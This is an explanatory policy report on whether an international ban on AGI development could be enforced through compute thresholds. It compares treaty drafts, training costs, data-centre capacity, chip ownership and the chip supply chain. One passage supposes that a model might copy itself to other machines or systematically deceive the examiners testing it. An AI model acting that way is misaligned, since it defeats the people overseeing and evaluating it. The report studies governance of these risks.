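# Could an international ban on AGI development be enforced? The role of compute concentration and data-centre scale

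## What would a ban on AGI forbid, and why is it usually written in terms of computing power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is one that substantially exceeds humans at all of them. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Many researchers and campaigners, and recently a few legislators, think nobody should build it until someone knows how to keep it under control, and some of them have drafted international agreements to prevent anyone from building it before then.

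These drafts mostly limit computing power, or compute, rather than asking inspectors to recognise an AGI. Compute means the computing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it. The reasoning is that the most advanced AI systems take so many specialised chips, so much electricity and so much money to make that few organisations can make them, and perhaps none can do so in secret. If that is right, inspectors can check compliance by counting physical things such as chips, but governments would have to rely on each other's word if it is wrong or no longer true in five years.

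Drafters distinguish making a model from using one. Training makes or changes a model by processing a huge amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the results improve. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A ban on development is mainly a ban on large-scale training, and it can let people keep using the AI they already have.

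Verification is also different from enforcement. Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping to an agreement, and enforcement is what the other parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Even with excellent verification, the other parties might know that a country is training a forbidden model but lack the means or the will to stop it.

### Measuring a training run

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it, and it follows from four quantities:

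size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Speed here means what a chip can do flat out. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed which the developer actually gets, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most people in this field use as a yardstick. One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, the sum comes to

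1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

or a one followed by 24 zeros.

Under this formula, fewer chips can do the same work if they run for longer. A hundred H100s would take 300 days. A ceiling on total FLOP therefore covers both slow and fast runs, but an inspector can't tell from looking at the chips how long the owner plans to run them, so some drafters also limit the number of chips or the total computing speed allowed in one place. Drafters also have to specify which operations count, because an H100 does roughly twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers train with 8-bit numbers.

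### Who has asked for a prohibition

The best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, dates from 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports developing it. One copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015.

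The signatories are an odd crowd. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. (An advocacy group's own poll deserves some caution.)

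Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, told the institute, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He has a point, because the signatories ask for a prohibition that would be lifted once a condition is met. They don't say who would judge whether it has been met, what exactly developers may not do in the meantime, or how anyone would check.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and direct the US government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the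 office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* likens to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) on the day the two sponsors unveiled the text. It urges governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". In November 2026, about 150 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a treaty between the United States and China, as Enikos reported in *«Stop The AI Race»*.

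The United Nations has not gone that far. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states that same month for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. His request does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

Most advocates of a ban want to prohibit superintelligence, and their proposals cover AGI largely as a consequence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is the fullest treaty draft so far and shows why. They expect AGI to arrive first. An AGI that could do AI research might then produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They want to halt progress before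 anyone builds such an AGI, so their ban on superintelligence also covers AGI.

### Why not simply outlaw the thing itself?

If a treaty simply banned superintelligence, an official would have to decide whether a particular training run would produce one. Nobody can currently do this, because a model's abilities emerge from training and developers find out afterwards what they have made.

People sympathetic to a ban have questioned how precisely it must define AGI. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the forum user TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions would really matter, given that courts handle them every day. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks they would matter a great deal. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) criticizes proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a rule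 could be applied only after the harm had happened, when there would be no court left to apply it.

Hernández replies to TsviBT that mistakes under an AGI ban would do more harm than mistakes in ordinary criminal law. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic, but society carries on. Criminal law also threatens people with prison, so they tend to keep well away from the line. She compares companies facing a fine to multinationals that arrange their taxes right up to the edge of evasion, with audited books to prove it is legal, and so avoid perhaps 80% of what the law intended. Avoidance on that scale would make an AGI ban worthless.

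She fears that legislators will copy the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and manipulative systems. On her reading a company may still build such a system internally, and the sanction is mostly a fine that arrives after deployment. (The American bill, with its prison terms, at least escapes the second complaint.)

Hernández wants a ban on precursors, the measurable things that someone must have or do before the catastrophe becomes possible. Some laws already work this way. European data-protection authorities can fine a company for inadequate security even if no deliberate breach has occurred, and an American exporter who supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever the intention. Her main model is nuclear arms control, where officials work with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium,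 or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km. Inspectors and exporters use these figures as benchmarks, more than treaties use them as prohibitions, but they still show that a precursor such as plutonium can be measured before it becomes a bomb.

The American bill shows how hard it is to do without such figures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is at least based on abilities, unlike the rules Hernández attacks, which are based on the disaster itself. But an official can still apply it only to a system that already exists. A new federal department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life and "supervise the destruction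 of artificial superintelligence", a duty that arises only after someone has built one. Much of the prevention would therefore depend on the temporary pause.

Compute is the obvious precursor to restrict, but Hernández calls compute caps a blunt proxy that policymakers will adopt if nobody gives them anything better. She predicts that company lawyers will find the grey zones around any cap. She would prefer thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other machines on its own or to deceive systematically, though she offers these only as illustrations.

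Her criticism is fair, but ability thresholds have a timing problem. An examiner can test whether a model can copy itself only after the training that made it dangerous has happened, and a model able to deceive systematically might also deceive the examiner. Officials can count chips and hours in advance, without examining a model, but this is a less precise measure of danger. Some very large models will be harmless, some smaller ones may not be, and a developer who stops just under the limit can try to compensate with better methods. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness, and would restrict some research into AI methods as well as the size of training runs.

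### ControlAI's objection to banning data centres

If compute is a precursor, a government could target the most visible part of it by stopping the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the chips. Sanders introduced a similar measure in the US Senate in March 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI.

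ControlAI wants superintelligence banned everywhere, but it opposes an American ban on building data centres. Leahy and Alfour give the group's reasons in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. Such a ban would leave existing data centres running and would not restrict developers in other countries. Companies that could not build at home might build in the United Arab Emirates or China, or put the money into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent model now costs about $73.

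In their second argument, Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its precursors, meaning chips, existing AI systems and everything else that goes into building it. They think any country should be happy to renounce superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens its owner first. But armies, laboratories and businesses use chips and current models, so a country that gave those up alone would weaken itself in the hope that its rivals would follow. ControlAI would therefore prohibit superintelligence outright, and regulate and monitor the precursors through international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

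This is a good argument against a moratorium in one country. It is much weaker against an international ceiling on compute, and Leahy and Alfour do not use it against one. They still have to specify what to monitor, and they too choose data centres and chips. The disagreement is mostly about what the law should name as forbidden, since inspectors would go to the same buildings under either wording.

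### The drafts and their ceilings

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors a training run or a group of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI and found numerical thresholds in four. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips such as the H100.) One is the MIRI draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute.

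The last column uses the formula above, assuming 40% utilisation throughout. Conversions from FLOP per second to H100-equivalents (one equals the computing speed of one H100) assume 16-bit numbers.

| Draft | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on chips or their speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | about 1,000 |
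| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed | about 10,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^19 (10,000) | about 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^20 (100,000) | about 1 million |

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips makes sense under the same formula. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster could not realistically train a forbidden model on it, at least not before the model was long out of date. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so some runs that legally need approval could go ahead without anyone noticing. Preventing runs above the upper threshold is evidently a much higher priority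 in the draft. The draft also sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without that ceiling, a developer could make a finished model much more capable.

The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, even though the people proposing them broadly want the same thing. Part of the reason is that nobody knows how much training compute yields a dangerous system, as Scher and colleagues say. They set their ceiling low because they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

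The ceilings also differ in what they would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download either model. The MIRI ceiling is lower than both figures, so under that agreement no developer could legally repeat training runs as large as these. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, about 250 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, so licensed developers could still train considerably larger models.

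A fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now will be more capable than one trained with that much compute today, "potentially much more", in the words of Scher and colleagues. A drafter who expects rapid improvement has to set the ceiling low at the start or persuade the parties to keep lowering it.

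The headline figures exaggerate the gap in one case. *A Narrow Path* bans computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a single system working at that limit would perform a little over 10^26 FLOP in a year and need almost eight years to reach 10^27. The speed limit therefore constrains a single system long before the limit on total training does. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a system at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

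A low ceiling gives a larger safety margin but is harder to police. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the 1,000 chips needed to exceed their ceiling in a month would cost about $31 million, while the million chips needed to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 in the same time would cost about $31 billion. Thousands of organisations could raise $31 million, but very few could spend $31 billion on chips, and people nearby would notice if they did. Whether anyone could hide a forbidden training run may therefore well depend on where a draft sets its ceiling.

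### Three tasks for any such ban

Once an agreement sets a threshold, the parties have to make sure that every group of chips above it is supervised. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide this work into three tasks.

- **Keep new chips inside the system.** Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a supervised facility and stop it from going anywhere else.
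- **Find the chips already outside it.** Companies and governments had bought millions of AI chips before any agreement existed. Owners would declare most of them on joining, and the monitors would have to locate the remainder.
- **Check what known chips do.** Inspectors establish that nobody is using a supervised facility for forbidden training. If they cannot be sure, they can insist that the operator switch the chips off.

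The tasks depend on one another. If new chips leak out, the search for hidden ones has to continue indefinitely. Otherwise it covers only the stock that existed when the agreement began, and a country that finds nothing suspicious in the first few years can relax a little. Failing to find hidden chips also undermines the supervision of declared ones, because inspectors who supervise every declared chip perfectly would still see, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, "only the compute that actors choose to show".

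They consider finding hidden chips the task most likely to fail as thresholds fall, yet drafters have given it less attention than checking known facilities. By their count, two of the four drafts with numerical ceilings, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Aguirre, contain no measures for finding hidden chips. The MIRI draft sets the lowest ceiling, so it needs such measures most, and it contains several, including satellite surveillance, monitoring of electricity use and protection for whistleblowers.

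## What does frontier training cost, and who could pay for it?

The cheaper a forbidden training run is, the more people could attempt one and the more places inspectors would have to watch. At the ceilings in the four drafts, the chip time for a single run would cost from about $1.4 million, roughly the price of a house in San Francisco, to about $1.4 billion, which hardly anyone can spend on one experiment.

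### How large are the largest runs?

Most published figures on frontier training come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25, and GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25. Grok-3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), took the most of any model on the list, at 4.6 × 10^26, or about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

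Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it was trained on, the compute can be calculated, because training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token, or word fragment. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Where a developer publishes neither, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative.

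The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. No public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026 was known in October 2026, and the list still had none in late November. However, OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to train its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and calls this its largest run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, gave about the same number and said they were Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. There are plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next.

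The number of chips gives only a rough range for the training compute, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would do about 10^20 FLOP per second. That is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in one month, which is less than Grok-3's training took, and 7.8 × 10^26 in three months.

Such a cluster would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 in under three hours. It would need nearly four months to reach the 10^27 ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, so Astra's final run may have stayed below that figure. But the cluster's peak speed is well above what either plan allows. Each of the four drafts would therefore have outlawed either the run or the machine OpenAI used for it.

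### Pricing two runs

To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work out how many hours of chip time a run needs and multiply by the rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (speed of each chip × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

A March 2026 estimate put the price of renting an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak speed, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly larger than Grok-3's, takes about 347 million chip-hours and costs about $700 million.

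Someone who doesn't want to rent, perhaps because cloud companies keep records of their customers, has to buy the chips. The table compares renting with buying. It assumes a 90-day run and uses the price of about $31,000 per H100 implied by Scher and colleagues.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Rental at $2 per chip-hour | H100s needed for 90 days | Price of those H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 320 | $10 million |
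| 10^25 | $14 million | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | 161,000 | $5 billion |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 322,000 | $10 billion |

The buyer still has to pay for a building, networking and power, but keeps the chips afterwards and can use them again.

The rental figures are a little optimistic. Denain and Wu expect H800s to reach only 15–35% utilisation in ordinary training, because the chips exchange data more slowly than H100s. Across their ranges for utilisation and price, the smaller run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million and the larger one between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Many organisations could afford the smaller run even at the top of its range.

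Another way to price a run is to count hardware depreciation and electricity instead of rent. On that basis, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. This may already have happened, but people outside the companies know too little about the models of 2026 to tell. At the H100 rental price, three months on Astra's cluster would cost about $1.1 billion.

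### The experiments before the final run

These prices are for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models.

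They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Three companies is a small sample and the error bars are wide, but the share of compute spending that goes to final runs seems unlikely to be near 100%.

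The final training run can shrink while a developer's total spending grows. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's earlier cost study, hardware accounted for 47–67% of the cost of developing a model and research staff for 29–49%. Energy accounted for only 2–6%, so expensive electricity would not deter developers.

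A violator who only wants to repeat the training of an existing model can skip most of the experiments and pay little more than the price in the table. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could match them for a fraction of the original cost. A government that wants to build the first AGI has no one to copy, so it would have to pay for the experiments too. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio is any guide, a programme ending in a $700 million training run would spend about $7 billion on compute in total.

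The leading companies now spend far more than that, though much of the money goes to serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and inference. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A secret project would have no customers, so it may not need a budget this large.

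### The largest data centres

A developer that rents chips uses a data centre that someone else built. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and was built by Amazon for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, led in September with 946 megawatts and is now second.

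Epoch AI's researchers estimate power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infer it from the cooling equipment they can see. They think about 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The table below adds Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimates of computing speed, some of which were projections at the time, and a Chinese site from its *Huawei Horinger*.

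| Site | Power for computing, November 2026 | Computing speed (H100-equivalents) | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 820,000 (June 2026) | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1.1 million (July 2026) | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1 million (November 2026) | not in Epoch's top five |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 (November 2026) | 351 MW in 2028 |

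The number of physical chips can be quite different from the number of H100-equivalents. Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic held an estimated 1.3 million of its own Trainium2 chips in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, and a Trainium2 is slower than an H100. (Epoch converts chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. Most chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the ratios come out much the same either way.)

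A typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing speed has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

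These sites are far larger than any single training run in Epoch's list requires. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 13 days and pass 10^24 in under 40 minutes. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Companies build at this scale because they also run experiments and serve customers. A government that wanted only one forbidden run could use a much smaller site and take longer. Horinger, with about 7% of Colossus 2's computing speed, could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about six months.

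But Horinger cost Huawei $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A one-gigawatt American site at Epoch's typical cost, with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, would cost about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. Horinger also needs roughly two and a half times as much power as that site would for the same computing speed. So a country that has to rely on Chinese chips would pay more for a forbidden training run and need a more conspicuous building.

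A cluster of 320 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling in three months. It would draw less than half a megawatt, including cooling, so the existence of gigawatt data centres is not evidence that a run of this size would be hard to hide.

### Who owns the chips?

According to Epoch data used by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world's AI chips had the combined speed of about 20.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the unit appears to be H100-equivalents.) Epoch attributed about 15.7 million of these to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. These were still the latest figures available in late November 2026.

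According to Epoch AI, five American hyperscalers (companies that build enormous data centres) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's computing speed, mostly in chips of Google's own design. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

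Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing time Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch doubts that smuggling could add the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the two countries together account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

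A US ban on AGI development at five companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power, and an agreement with China would add most of the other major developers. This concentration is more encouraging for advocates of a ban than any of the training costs. Their task would be much harder if fifty countries each owned 2% of the computing power.

Owning chips is not the same as using them, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch's central estimates of how much the leading American developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

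- OpenAI, 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind, 1.58 million
- Anthropic, 1.19 million
- Meta's superintelligence lab, about 1 million
- SpaceXAI, 615,000

Some of these estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, other products and cloud customers.

Together, the five developers used about 30% of the world's total. Much of the other 70% is used to recommend videos, place advertisements, improve search results or serve cloud companies' customers. Its owners could in principle switch much of it to training, so a treaty that covered only the famous AI labs would miss most of the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors or building firms may jointly own some of the chips it attributes to a technology company. Even when ownership is simple, a site's owner and user can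 be different companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, its older site, but Epoch lists Anthropic as the user, so a treaty would have to specify which of them is responsible for a forbidden training run there.

Chips can also be in a different country from their owner. Epoch AI estimates that a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, and expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have 2 million by 2028. The Malaysian site could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under two months. A government with such a site on its territory could seize it instead of paying to build one, but it would have trouble keeping the seizure secret and would need engineers willing to run the site.

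Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the largest owners of compute, made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and analysts projected $600–700 billion for 2026, according to Quartz (2026). After the companies reported first-quarter results, their planned total for 2026 stood at about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this spending is for AI. Even these companies are reaching the limits of what they can pay from income. According to Epoch AI, their capital spending, together with Oracle's, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

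### How many could pay?

Nobody keeps a list of organisations that could afford a forbidden training run, so what follows is guesswork based on typical company and government budgets.

Training with 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, costs $1.4 million if the chips are rented or $10 million if they are bought. Tens of thousands of companies could afford to rent the chips, as could most research universities, many rich individuals and almost every government. Thousands of organisations could still afford to buy them.

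Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive chips. But their proposed ceiling is far below the frontier, and someone willing to wait three months could exceed it with only a few hundred chips. Their 16-chip limit suggests that they are aware of this. At that scale price is no barrier, so enforcement depends entirely on tracking and finding chips.

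Fewer companies and governments could afford a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but several hundred companies and perhaps a hundred governments could still find the $700 million if they badly wanted to. A full research programme would cost ten times as much. Perhaps a few dozen companies and a few dozen governments could afford that $7 billion, and most of them would have to give up something important to do it.

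Those who could pay would still need the chips. A three-month run of that size takes 161,000 H100s or the equivalent, and very few owners have that many in one place. About a dozen companies are realistic candidates today: the five American developers, the cloud companies that supply them and a handful of Chinese companies. Near the frontier, access to chips and to people who know how to use them seems to limit developers more than money does.

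The 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by "other" owners illustrate the difference between the two levels. Over three months, they could carry out about 20 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10,000 of 10^24 FLOP. Most of these owners are surely ordinary businesses with no interest in building an AGI, but an inspector would still have to check them.

The small group of developers near the frontier may also grow. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company can make several of them, so the number of developers could be much lower. Still, many more organisations might be able to exceed a given compute ceiling by 2030 than the dozen that could in 2026, unless an agreement stops the build-up of chips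 first.

### Does DeepSeek disprove the capital barrier?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled far more expensive American ones. In its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. People often cite DeepSeek as proof that money is no barrier at all, and argue that if a little-known company could train a model for that amount, a ban that relies on the cost of training has already failed.

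Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The figure is quite plausible for a run of that size, however. Scher and colleagues put R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the formula used earlier, at 40% utilisation, converts that into 2.78 million chip-hours. (The match is closer than it deserves to be, since DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers.)

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, so it isn't comparable with the billions that OpenAI spends on everything. DeepSeek itself said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, its total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The company also trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $64 million at the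 H100 price above.

DeepSeek also benefited from research that others had paid for. A company behind the frontier can read published papers or train its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and DeepSeek of doing the same on a smaller scale. Denain and Wu looked for this advantage in the spending figures. They expected followers to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction but Z.ai's don't, so this evidence is inconclusive.

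Training a model near the frontier still requires a lot of capital, even after DeepSeek. Grok-3 came out a month after DeepSeek's R1 and took more than 100 times as much compute. Anyone who wants to go beyond the best existing models also has to pay for the research, because there is no leader to copy.

The objection succeeds against the ceiling in MIRI's draft. R1 took four times as much compute as the draft would allow, and a company that few people outside China had heard of paid for it without visible strain. The methods are public, and anyone can download the model and build on it. If a dangerous system can one day be trained with 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues fear, the price will deter hardly anyone from trying.

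## Can the supply of AI chips be controlled?

Only a handful of companies can carry out the hardest steps in making an AI chip, and one of those steps has a single supplier. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a few factories before anyone buys them. Tracking the chips afterwards is harder. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips out of China, but its prosecutors now bring smuggling cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars, and in one case billions.

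### From design to server

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms.

The foundry uses patterned light to print the circuits onto silicon discs. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies EUV machines.

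TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Koopmanschap and Barten list three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The industry again depends on TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor on one base. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative that matches TSMC's scale or its yield, the share of finished chips that work.

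Server makers such as Super Micro then build the packaged chips into servers. Many companies can do this, so there is no longer a bottleneck from this step on, and finished servers ship as ordinary freight.

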